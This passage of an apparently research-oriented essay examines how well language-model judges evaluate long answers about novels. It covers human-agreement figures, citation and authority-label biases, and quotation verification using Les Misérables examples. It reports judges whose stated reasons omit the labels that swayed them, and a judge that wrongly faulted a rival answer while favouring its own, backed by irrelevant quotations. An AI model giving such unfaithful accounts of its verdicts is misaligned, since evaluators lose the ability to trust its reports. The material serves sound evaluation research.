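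Three further annotators with doctorates matched the resulting labels 79.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two languages. GPT-5 matched them 62.5 per cent of the time, o1-mini 60.9 and GPT-4o 57.5. Always choosing the longer answer gave 47.7 per cent. Ties accounted for much of the disagreement. In a test of seven judges that did not include GPT-5, GPT-4o did best, and it recognized only 9 per cent of the English ties and 15 per cent of the Chinese ones. Tripathi and colleagues found that smaller models also tended not to declare ties.

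Fan and colleagues also tested several judges on the expert comparisons that Xu and colleagues published in 2023, which have no ties or reference answers. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 68.9 per cent of the time, and the older, much smaller Qwen2.5-32B 74.2 per cent. The set has only about 260 comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that a stronger model is automatically a better judge. All these models are older than the ones now in use.

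*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is far larger, with 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but its labels were collected less carefully. Most are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. As in *LitBench*, a later comment that outscores an earlier one counts as preferred, although few voters can have compared the two side by side. The dataset excludes requests for personal opinions and advice, so its questions lean towards factual explanation.

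On a sample of this data, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 69.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout about 68 per cent. A simple statistical model called logistic regression also scored 68 per cent. It starts from ratings of each answer on nine features, including coherence, completeness, conciseness and factuality, and multiplies the difference between the two answers on each feature by a fixed weight. If d is the sum of these weighted differences, then

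P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each answer's strength calculated from its ratings. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). If the coherence weight is taken at face value, an answer rated one point higher for coherence than another, and equal on everything else, would win about 64 per cent of the time. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31). Jahan and colleagues suggest this is because long-winded answers can score well on relevance and still put people off.

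The result shows that a fixed formula can combine ratings from a nine-item checklist about as well as GPT-4o can reach a verdict in one step. It doesn't show that a judge model adds nothing, because language models produced several of the ratings, including those for coherence and completeness. For literature, someone would first have to decide which features matter, because the checklist was designed for explanations and doesn't cover originality or close attention to the text. The paper also reports that the order and length of answers affected some of the judges.

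Researchers can also compare human and model scores for single answers. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,079 answers by seven models for correctness and informativeness. They compared these ratings with the model judges' ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ambiguous factual questions, the correlation was 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for Claude 3.5 and 0.32 for Gemini 2.0. More detailed scoring criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.55.

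The benefit of using a judge depended on the kind of question. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, slightly higher than the judge with either prompt. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, ROUGE-L was nearly useless, while the judge with detailed criteria had correlations between 0.55 and 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers. Interpretive questions about novels are more like the open-ended questions, which is a point in favour of judge models.

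A high correlation doesn't mean that the judge and the readers give similar scores. On the ambiguous factual questions, most human ratings were around 5 out of 5, while GPT-4o's clustered around 3. Xian and colleagues suggest that the model was simply stricter. This strictness does no harm in a ranking, but it would matter to a teacher who used the scores as marks.

### How far do readers agree with one another?

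It is fairer to compare all these percentages with human scores than with 100. GPT-5's 62.5 per cent on *LFQA-E* is some 17 points below what well-qualified people achieved. The two annotators who labelled each pair also disagreed at times. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.65, even though each had to pass a trial before starting.

The literature students in *LitSeg* agreed with each other about as much. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.65 among those who knew the books and 0.53 among those working from extracts. The two groups worked on different datasets, so knowledge of the books may not explain the gap. In the same project, two literary experts rated passages from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness and coherence. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical ratings where 1 is perfect, was only about 0.5.

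Bonomo and colleagues report a tau of 0.79 between their two raters on LiteraryQA. This figure isn't comparable to the judges' 0.52 to 0.69, so the two don't show that the judges are nearly as good as people. The human figure appears to compare scores for individual answers, where disagreement is much more visible than in averages over 500 answers.

A short calculation shows how human disagreement limits the possible score. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each reader independently picks it with probability p. Two readers then agree with probability

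p² + (1 − p)².

If two readers agree on 80 per cent of pairs, p, the chance that a reader is right, is about 0.89. A flawless judge would then agree with a single reader only 89 per cent of the time, and a judge as good as the readers would agree 80 per cent of the time. If the label were the majority verdict of three such readers, the flawless judge's agreement would rise to about 96 per cent, which is a good reason to collect several human verdicts on each pair.

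The calculation counts disagreement as error, which is often wrong for literature. Two careful readers may prefer different answers because they understand the novel differently, and a majority vote then discards one defensible reading. Law examiners disagreed in a similar way in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which three trained examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. People and models agreed closely where the marking rules were explicit, but where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgement, two examiners took one coherent approach and the third took another.

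On those disputed items, 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the majority's range. None reproduced the third examiner's marks, whatever the model's size, price or maker. The sample is tiny, but the problem is likely to be worse for novels, where no marking rules exist and critics value unusual but defensible readings. A judge chosen because it agrees most often with a panel of readers could be the one that follows the standard interpretation most closely.

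### When the other rater is also a model

Some of the highest agreement figures involve no human readers. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, scored 100 short stories on twelve literary qualities, such as moral reflection and access to characters' inner lives, and report inter-rater agreement of more than 94 per cent. Both raters were GPT-5-mini, but one revised its scores over five rounds and the other scored each story once. The two raters counted as agreeing if their scores were less than half a point apart on a scale from 1 to 5.

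According to the paper's limitations section, the reported reliability is consistency between two model-based evaluators, not agreement with human experts. The conclusion nevertheless describes this reliability as comparable to expert literary criticism, although the study includes no scores from critics.

Even as a measure of consistency, 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the scores varied little. The canonical stories averaged 4.15 for their treatment of emotion, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Two unrelated scores drawn from a normal distribution with that spread would fall within half a point of each other about 75 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent with the pulp stories' standard deviation of 0.24. Scores for single qualities probably vary more than these averages, which would lower the rate of chance agreement, but some of the agreement surely comes from the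 narrow range.

It is also unclear whether the second rater worked independently. According to the main text, it did not see the first rater's output, but according to an appendix, it received all five rounds. If the appendix is right, the second rater was reviewing the first one's work, so we would expect high agreement.

GPT-5-mini gave the stories almost the same average score whether it had only the text (3.74) or only the title and author (3.72). Wang and Zhou see this partly as evidence that the scores capture real literary qualities, but they acknowledge that the model may have drawn on what it learned about well-known works in training. If so, it could have been scoring a story's reputation in both cases, which is a reason for caution when judging answers about famous books.

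Researchers often compare a judge model with a second model because suitable human readers are hard to find. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) compared four judge models with one another because raters with two languages and literary training are scarce and expensive. The models agreed on 88.9 per cent of the relative rankings of translation systems, but their agreement on individual translations was much weaker, with taus between 0.36 and 0.62. The paper treats this agreement as confirmation that the judges detect real differences in quality, but the models would agree just as well if they shared the same biases.

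How often two models agree with each other can be a poor guide to how often they agree with human readers. On the English pairs in *LFQA-E*, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B each matched the human labels slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, yet their kappa with each other was only 0.06. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of machine-written surveys of academic research, agreement between Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 was above 0.7 on every criterion, including those where they matched human experts poorly. The experts' agreement with one another on overall usefulness was 0.861, so the subjectivity of the task can't explain all of the models' failures. The paper's explanation is that both models favoured fluent, well-formatted text and paid too little attention to whether the cited research supported the claims. Adding a third model with the same preference would make a wrong verdict look more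 secure without correcting it.

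## Do judges reward answers that quote or cite their evidence?

Judge models react to citations and to labels that claim expertise, sometimes strongly. It is much less clear whether they reward quotations from a novel, because none of the main experiments adds or removes quotations. Those experiments also use other kinds of text: scientific answers, everyday explanations, single factual claims and short stories.

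A citation points to a source, for instance by author, title, page or number, while an evidence quotation reproduces the source's words. An answer about *Les Misérables* can refer the reader to a chapter without quoting it, or quote a line without saying where it comes from.

After the police leave, the bishop tells Valjean, in Isabel Hapgood's translation, "It is your soul that I buy from you." Suppose two answers argue that the silver is a payment as well as a gift, and only one of them includes this line. If a judge prefers that answer, there are three possible explanations:

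- The line supports the claim, because the bishop himself speaks of buying.
- The line makes the answer longer, and the judge likes longer answers.
- The line looks authoritative, because quotation marks suggest that the writer had the book open.

A quotation is a good reason to prefer an answer only if it supports the answer's claims. A fair test therefore needs an irrelevant quotation, which would add the same length and scholarly look without supporting anything.

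### Citations in scientific answers

The largest study of how judges respond to citations, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), uses long answers to scientific questions. Hou and colleagues had four judge models compare answer pairs from two existing collections of human preferences, leaving out ties. SciArena supplied 12,249 pairs, with verdicts from 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169, with verdicts from 31 PhD-level annotators. The human annotators could look up the cited sources, but the judge models saw only the question and the two answers.

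The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, which its developers trained specifically to compare answers. All four are open models, and none is close to the strongest now in use. Each judged every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 24,498 verdicts per judge on SciArena and 338 on ResearchQA. The prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations" as criteria, so the judges were expected to pay some attention to citations.

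Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations in each answer and also their diversity, or how evenly they were spread over different sources:

diversity = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources twice each has a diversity of 2. If it instead cites one of them five times and the other three once each, it still has eight citations, but its diversity falls to about 1.55.

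They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to each set of verdicts. Like the simpler regression that Jahan and colleagues used, it gives each difference between the two answers a weight, but it also adjusts for the kind of question and the systems that wrote the answers. Adjusting for the systems matters because the same 23 appear repeatedly in SciArena. If a strong system also cites many different sources, the regression should attribute most of its wins to the system and not to its citations. The regression also adjusts for answer length, how much content appears in only one of the two answers, and the order in which a judge saw the answers.

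The table shows results for SciArena. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer on that measure grows by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between pairs).

| Who judged | More diverse citations | More citations | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +11.3 |
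| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | +9.2 |

People and judges both favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources, and the effect was roughly three to four times as large for the judges. The human effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points. People also disfavoured answers with a large number of citations. Llama did too, and Skywork did so far more strongly, while the other two judges showed no preference either way.

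Citation diversity may have had a smaller effect on people than on the judges partly because human verdicts probably contain more random variation, which shrinks every effect in a regression like this one. Unique content also had a much smaller effect on people than on the judges. In the researchers' verdicts, the effect of citation diversity was about 0.42 times the effect of unique content. The ratio was 0.38 for Gemma and 0.34 for Qwen, so these two gave citation diversity no more weight relative to content than people did. Llama (0.66) and Skywork (0.77) gave it more. The human ratio is very uncertain, but it suggests a smaller gap between people and judges than the raw figures do.

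On ResearchQA, by contrast, human annotators rewarded citation diversity more than the model judges did. A one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points with human annotators, 7.8 with Llama and 8.8 with Gemma, and had no significant effect on Qwen or Skywork. A larger number of citations again hurt an answer with human annotators (−6.5 points) but had no reliable effect on any judge. The intervals are wide because there were only 169 pairs, and all of the answers came from two systems.

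Some answers in ResearchQA contained a numbered citation with no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cited. People penalized these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while the estimates for the judges ranged from −2.3 to +1.2 and none was significant. A reader can spot a mismatch without opening the sources, so the judges' lack of access to them doesn't explain this difference.

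Hou and colleagues warn that all these regressions show correlations, not causes. An answer that draws on many sources may also be better argued, and a judge may prefer it for that reason. The measure of unique content can't rule this out, because it shows only how much the answers differ in meaning, not which one is better.

### What happened to answers with damaged references

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the ResearchQA pairs to look for a causal effect. They picked one answer in each pair at random and damaged its reference list, leaving the text and its citation numbers unchanged. They changed each publication year to a future year, changed it to a wrong past year, shuffled the words in each title, or swapped the web addresses between entries.

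False years and scrambled titles reduced all four judges' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapped web addresses reduced it by 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. Hou and colleagues also looked at answers that a judge had originally preferred in both orders. After the titles were scrambled, the judge switched to the other answer in at least one order in 36 to 46 per cent of these cases. With wrong past years, it switched in 37 to 67 per cent.

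The judges evidently take the reference lists into account, and marking down a garbled title is reasonable. But a careful checker would probably penalize a future publication date, which is impossible, more than a wrong past year. Instead, the wrong past year hurt answers more with every judge, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Perhaps the models had learned roughly when some of the papers appeared. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges' preferences depend on whether citations are valid.

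Answers about literature seldom have a reference list. They are more likely to cite chapter or page numbers, which a judge can't check without the right edition of the book.

### Invented sources

A fake source provides no real support, so adding one to an answer tests more directly whether judges reward the appearance of authority. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo invent sources and attached them in brackets to one answer in a pair. The sources were web addresses, attributions to a famous politician or scientist, or books with an author, a year and a page number. The researchers call the attributions "quotes", but the template for them has only a name, a year and the topic of an interview, with no quoted words. The experiment therefore tested citations and attributions, not quotations.

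Six judges, now several generations old, compared 150 pairs before and after the addition. The questions came from general collections that included coding and role-play, not literature. The judges ran with some randomness, so they sometimes gave different verdicts on the same pair. The table therefore gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each addition and the share that stayed the same when the pair was unchanged.

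| Judge | Nothing added | Invented book | Invented attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 78.5% | 74.5% |

The invented book made GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts 28 points less stable but had almost no effect on GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4o's stability fell by 12.5 points, even though it is newer than GPT-4 Turbo. These differences are approximate because the figures in the first column come from a larger set of 439 pairs. Invented web addresses affected the verdicts least.

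The table doesn't show whether the changed verdicts favoured the answer with the fake source. In the one example Ye and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to that answer, in which an invented web address had been added to a paragraph about extreme poverty. They say the judge used the fake reference to justify its choice, but the printed verdict praises the answer for its World Bank statistics, which were there before the address was added. The switch is consistent with a preference for fake authority, but it could also be random variation in the judge's verdicts.

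Some evidence suggests that an invented source can make a model more suspicious. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) built a benchmark of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations. Seven models responded to one claim at a time, so the study did not test how models judge between answers.

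All seven models made more errors on true claims when the claims had a fabricated citation than when they had no citation. The increase in error rate ranged from 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5.4 mini's error rate rose from 17.6 to 37.3 per cent. Khurana and colleagues describe this as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority. This interpretation is odd, because a model that deferred to the citation should have accepted the claim.

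The results for false claims suggest another explanation, at least for some models. Fabricated citations lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points. These three models also rejected more true claims, as one would expect if citations made them more sceptical of the claims they accompanied. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, which fits neither deference to citations nor general scepticism.

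The supposed prestige of the journal hardly mattered. Average error rates differed by at most 3.7 points across four levels of prestige, and they didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige. The wording of the citation mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" and the source was the worst or second-worst format for five of the seven models. If models that judge answers about literature behave similarly, the phrase that introduces a quotation could affect a verdict as much as the quotation does.

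### Expert labels and the reasons judges give

A label can make an answer seem more authoritative without changing its text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added a sentence about the source of each text, for instance that a human expert wrote one answer and an unknown source produced the other. Then they swapped the labels and asked the models to compare the texts again.

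On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 per cent of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44 per cent of the time when the second answer had it. On the stories, labelling one text as written by a human and the other as written by a language model shifted choices towards the supposedly human text, by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. Neither judge ever mentioned a label when explaining its verdicts.

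*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. The human label shifted judges' choices toward the story that carried it by between 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 45 (Gemma 3 27B). Calling one author educated and the other uneducated had an even larger effect on some judges, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 65 points and Qwen3 235B's by 74, but GPT-4o's by 8.

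Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity mostly produced small shifts in no consistent direction. This suggests that the judges responded to what the labels implied about quality, and not just to the presence of a label. These shifts also give a rough estimate of the noise. One ethnicity label moved a judge by 8 points, so a shift of 6 or 7 points on 100 pairs, such as GPT-4o's preference for human over unknown authors on ELI5, may be due to chance.

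Judges mentioned the labels more often when they compared explanations (ELI5) than when they compared stories (LitBench). Averaged over all judges and labels, they mentioned the label in 10 per cent of their reasons on ELI5 and 2 per cent on LitBench, although the labels had more influence on LitBench (23 points against 18). The difference was most striking for Qwen3 235B, which mentioned the author's education in 76 per cent of its reasons on ELI5 but only 13 per cent on LitBench, where that label strongly affected its choices.

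Of the material here, the stories are closest to literary interpretation, since neither has a single correct standard. But both experiments asked for the verdict before the reason, and a judge that reasons first might mention a label more often. Even so, a judge's explanation doesn't reliably show what decided its verdict unless an experiment confirms it.

### Did GraphRAG's judge credit quotations?

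The only evidence about quotations in these studies comes from judges' explanations. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that answers broad questions about large collections of text. A language model first extracts people, places and other entities from the collection, groups those that are closely related, and summarizes each group. The system then answers from these summaries. The paper mainly compared it with ordinary retrieval, which answers from original passages.

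The test used about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles, with 125 questions on each. A judge model compared answers on comprehensiveness, diversity, directness and "empowerment", meaning how well an answer helps the reader understand the topic and form an informed judgement. Systems that drew on the whole collection, including GraphRAG, clearly beat ordinary retrieval on comprehensiveness and diversity, but the results on empowerment were mixed.

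To find out why, Edge and colleagues had a language model analyse the judge's reasoning. According to the analysis, specific examples, quotes and citations were key to helping readers reach an informed understanding. The researchers suggested adjusting GraphRAG to preserve more of these details. The explanation is plausible because a summary usually discards its source's exact wording, which leaves the system with less to quote.

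So the judge seems to have credited quotations in its explanations, but the study doesn't show whether they changed its verdicts. Edge and colleagues didn't vary the number of quotations, and the analysis groups them with examples and citations. The judge did at least compare the answers before giving a verdict, unlike the judges in the label experiments. The researchers also checked its verdicts on comprehensiveness and diversity against counts of the factual claims in each answer. When the judge had a clear favourite, it agreed with the counts in 78 per cent of comparisons for comprehensiveness and about 70 per cent for diversity. The researchers had no such check for empowerment.

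Later researchers have kept the criterion. *FG-RAG* (2025) reports its own system's win rates for empowerment against an earlier one, LightRAG, in five comparisons. They range from 61.6 to 74.0 per cent, and each is within four points of the overall win rate in the same comparison. FG-RAG's answers may have been better in every way, or the judge may have applied one overall preference to every criterion. In the second case, a high win rate for empowerment would be weak evidence that the judge rewards quotations.

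### A controlled test with quotations

A search for an experiment that adds verbatim quotations to literary answers, or removes them, found none. The test would not be difficult to run. The experimenter would write several versions of the same answer that differ in only one sentence. For the claim that the bishop treats the silver as a payment, the versions could be:

| Version | Added sentence |
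|---|---|
| No quotation | He wants something from Valjean in return for it. |
| Relevant quotation | "It is your soul that I buy from you." |
| Irrelevant quotation | "he had occupied the see of D—— since 1806" |
| Invented quotation | "With this silver I pay for your new life." |

The irrelevant quotation comes from the opening of the novel, and the invented one isn't in the book. All four additions are nine words long, so a preference for longer answers can't explain any difference between them. The version without a quotation restates the claim, which adds length but no evidence.

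If a judge prefers the relevant quotation to the irrelevant one, it is responding to the support that the quotation gives, because the two look equally scholarly. If it prefers the irrelevant quotation to the plain sentence, it is rewarding the appearance of evidence. A preference for the plain sentence would be harder to interpret. A date from the bishop's career is a distraction in an answer about the silver, and the judge could mark the answer down for that even if it tends to favor quotation marks.

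Comparing the relevant and invented quotations tests whether authenticity matters. A judge without the book may be unable to tell which quotation is genuine, unless the novel is as famous as this one. The experimenter should therefore include obscure books and run the comparison both with and without the source passage in the prompt. How well judges detect false quotations is a separate question.

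A fifth version with no added sentence would show how much length alone affects the judge's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a similar control for general answers. It uses 50 pairs in which the longer answer adds elaboration but no new facts, and 25 in which the shorter answer is a complete one cut to about 40 per cent of its length. A judge that based its choice only on length should choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that based it on quality should do so only in the second set, where the shorter answer is missing content.

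A sixth version could quote nothing and end with "(volume I, book 2, chapter 12)", where the bishop's line appears. That would separate the effect of a citation from that of a quotation. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses this kind of edit to test authority bias, inserting bracketed citation markers without changing the original prose. For two other kinds of edit, which do change the prose, six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check that the edits hadn't damaged them. Quotations would need the same check, because a badly placed one can interrupt an argument.

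The added sentence is very conspicuous when a judge sees two versions of one answer side by side. The experimenter should also compare each version with an answer by a different writer, which is closer to how people use judges. These rival answers should vary in quality. Ye and colleagues found that judges were easier to sway on their general collections than on factual questions, and suggested that this was because the paired answers in the general collections were closer in quality.

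Every pair needs an order swap, and the test needs more questions than most studies use. If a judge has no preference, its win rate over n independent questions will vary around 50 per cent with a standard error of

√(0.25 / n).

Bohnet and colleagues used 200 questions to rank answers about novels. With that many questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the 95 per cent interval is about 7 points either way. This is too wide to detect an effect of 5 points, roughly the smallest effect of citation diversity on a judge in SciArena. With 800 questions, the interval narrows to about 3.5 points either way, and judging all six pairs of the four main versions in both orders would take 9,600 calls. The questions should come from many novels, because several questions about the same scene provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

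Finally, literary readers should judge a sample of the same pairs. The literature students in *LitSeg* followed a guideline that favours the more precise of two accurate answers, and under that rule an answer with a relevant quotation often deserves to win. A judge that prefers relevant quotations as often as such readers do is not biased. But if the judge also prefers irrelevant and invented quotations to plain prose, and the readers don't, anyone could raise an answer's score by adding lines from the book or making them up.

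## Can a judge tell whether a quotation is genuine and supports the claim?

A program can check whether quoted words occur in a book, but deciding what they mean there and whether they support a claim takes interpretation. On medical texts, one judge model has agreed with human annotators about whether evidence supports a claim as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. On *Les Misérables*, the judge in the DeepMind study cited two genuine but irrelevant passages to support a false statement.

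The table splits the check into three steps, with examples about the bishop's silver.

| Step | What to establish | A quotation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The words occur in the text. | "With this silver I pay for your new life", which is not in the novel |
| Context | They mean there what the answer says they mean. | "I gave you the candlesticks too", quoted to show that the silver was a gift all along |
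| Support | They make the claim more credible. | "he had occupied the see of D—— since 1806", quoted to show that the silver is a payment |

The bishop's line about the candlesticks is genuine and seems to support the claim, but it is part of his lie to the police. A judge can detect this only if it has the context of the scene.

### What string matching can settle

String matching, in which a program searches the text for the same sequence of characters, takes little computation and needs no language model. In its strictest form, it rejects a quotation that has a curly apostrophe where the source has a straight one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of quotations in medical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ignore differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and the shape of quotation marks. They also accept a quotation with an ellipsis if the source contains the pieces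 on either side of it in the same order. The program disregards pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer pieces.

That rule suits medical guidelines better than novels. In Hapgood's translation of *Les Misérables*, the bishop tells Valjean, "Jean Valjean, my brother, you no longer belong to evil, but to good." The program would accept "Jean Valjean, my brother, you … belong to evil," which reverses the meaning by omitting "no longer."

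Translations cause the opposite error. In Hapgood's translation the bishop says "It is your soul that I buy from you", while in Charles Wilbour's he says "It is your soul that I am buying for you". Hugo's French allows both. A program that has only Hapgood's version would report Wilbour's as an invention. The choice of translation also affects whether the quotation supports a claim, since "from you" makes the silver look like a payment to Valjean and "for you" doesn't.

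Looser matching helps less than one might expect. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, repair slightly misquoted passages by finding the most similar text in the source. They measure similarity with the Jaccard index:

J = (different words that both passages contain) / (different words that either contains).

Their threshold is 0.7. Hapgood's and Wilbour's sentences share 7 of 12 distinct words, so J is 0.58 and the match fails. "It is not your soul that I buy from you" shares 9 of 10 distinct words with Hapgood's sentence, so J is 0.9 and the match succeeds, although the meaning is reversed. The threshold may work well for repairing quotations, but it is a poor test of whether they are genuine.

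Giving every system and the judge the same edition avoids most false alarms. It does nothing about misleading ellipses.

### Do Fantine and the bishop meet?

One question that Bohnet and colleagues generated asks how the relationship between the "fallen woman" and the "man of God" shapes the "redeemed soul". GPT-4 Turbo, answering from memory, noted that Fantine and Bishop Myriel never meet and argued that the bishop's kindness reaches her through Valjean. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the whole book, described how each influenced Valjean.

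As the judge, Gemini chose its own answer as the more accurate one. It marked GPT-4's statement as incorrect on the grounds that the two characters do meet when "Jean Valjean, as Monsieur Madeleine, rescues Fantine" from arrest.

Madeleine is the name Valjean takes when he becomes a factory owner and mayor. The judge wrote this in the same sentence, yet it treated Valjean's meeting with Fantine as the bishop's. The novel's dates rule that out, so GPT-4 was right. The newspapers announce the bishop's death at the beginning of 1821, and Javert arrests Fantine in January 1823.

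The judge quoted two passages in support. The first, from the account of Fantine's dismissal from Madeleine's factory, explains that Madeleine knew nothing about it because he almost never entered the women's workroom. It doesn't mention the bishop, and if anything it suggests that even Madeleine had little contact with Fantine at this point. The second describes Valjean hurrying across the fields in 1815, after the bishop has let him go, and Fantine isn't in it. Both passages are in the novel, so a string matcher would have found them, and a reader who saw two verified quotations might have trusted a false verdict.

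The judge also compared Gemini's answer with two others to the same question, and its quotations had a different problem in each verdict. In one, it cited a passage as showing how Fantine's suffering and the bishop's mercy changed Valjean. The passage describes his years as a convict, before he had met either of them, and the quotation's ellipsis skips over a chapter break. In the other, the judge illustrated the bishop's view of justice with a scene in which he hears how a magistrate tricked a woman into betraying her lover, and asks where the couple will be tried. The scene is a good choice, but the quotation ends before the bishop asks where the prosecutor will be tried, which is the point of the scene.

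The judge wrote its verdict before its evidence, so the mistake about the meeting may have justified GPT-4's loss after the fact rather than caused it. But the prompt put accuracy first, so the supposed error was enough to decide the comparison. These verdicts also come from one 2024 model on a single question, so we can't infer from them how often such mistakes occur.

### Finding the quotation a critic used

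In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) ran a larger test of how well models connect quotations with literary arguments. They gave models a whole novel and a piece of published criticism with one quotation missing, and asked them to supply it. They started with a collection of 78,000 excerpts and used programs and language models to filter out those that were garbled or gave the answer away. One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature, then reviewed 400 and kept 292 from seven novels.

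The same researcher attempted 40 of the passages, using a searchable copy of each novel and its Wikipedia summary. The table gives the share of quotations found when the models had to explain their choice first.

| Who searched | All 292 passages | The 40 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% | 40.0% |
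| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| Researcher | – | 55.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge that misread the Fantine story, found fewer than two in five of the missing quotations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better and beat the researcher by 25 quotations to 22, too small a difference to show that the model reads better than a specialist. The models also tended to return too much text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers averaged three times the length of the missing quotation, GPT-4.1's almost five times and the researcher's about twice. The scoring program accepted partial matches, so a long answer that included the right sentence could still count.

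Some of the success came from matching words. In 39 passages the critic analyses the quotation closely and so repeats parts of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 79.5 per cent of those quotations.

One of the harder cases concerns Roger Chillingworth, the vengeful husband in *The Scarlet Letter*, whom the critic calls melodramatic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his uneven shoulders as the critic's supporting quotation. The researcher considered that passage too, but correctly chose one in which a "writhing horror" crosses Chillingworth's face like a snake, because its exaggerated language suited the word "melodrama".

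In another case the official answer is debatable. A critic of *Frankenstein* argues that nobody really hears Elizabeth's plea for Justine, a servant on trial for murder, and compares the jury with Frankenstein, who is too preoccupied to understand the women around him. The critic quoted Frankenstein's remark that "my imagination was busy in scenes of evil and despair", but the researcher and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the sentence describing how the public turned on Justine after the plea. Frankenstein's remark is about a night before the trial, so a judge that was strict about context might have preferred the sentence that was counted as wrong. Thai and Iyyer conclude that several passages can plausibly support one claim.

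Any test that compares a quotation with a stored answer will therefore penalize good evidence that its author didn't think of. The figures are not error rates for judges. Checking one quotation should be easier than finding it in a book of about 85,000 tokens, if the judge has the surrounding scene.

### Genuine quotations that prove too little

Developers found a way to ensure that quotations were genuine fairly early. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, describes GopherCite, which searched the web and returned an answer with a supporting quotation. The program let the model continue a quotation only with words that came next in the source, so the model could not invent one. Human raters found its answers satisfactory for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set of explanatory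 ones.

Choosing the right words to quote is the harder task. Yeginbergen and colleagues had two small open models answer questions and cite both a document and a verbatim excerpt after each claim. They scored each type of citation with F1, which is high only if a model cites most of the right material and little else. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields, Qwen3-8B scored 56.4 out of 100 for documents and 5.6 for excerpts. When a program forced every excerpt to be verbatim, the scores rose to 65.8 and 27.2. The excerpt score has the same weakness as the *Frankenstein* case because it compares the model's choice with one annotated passage. That weakness is unlikely to explain the whole gap between document and excerpt scores.

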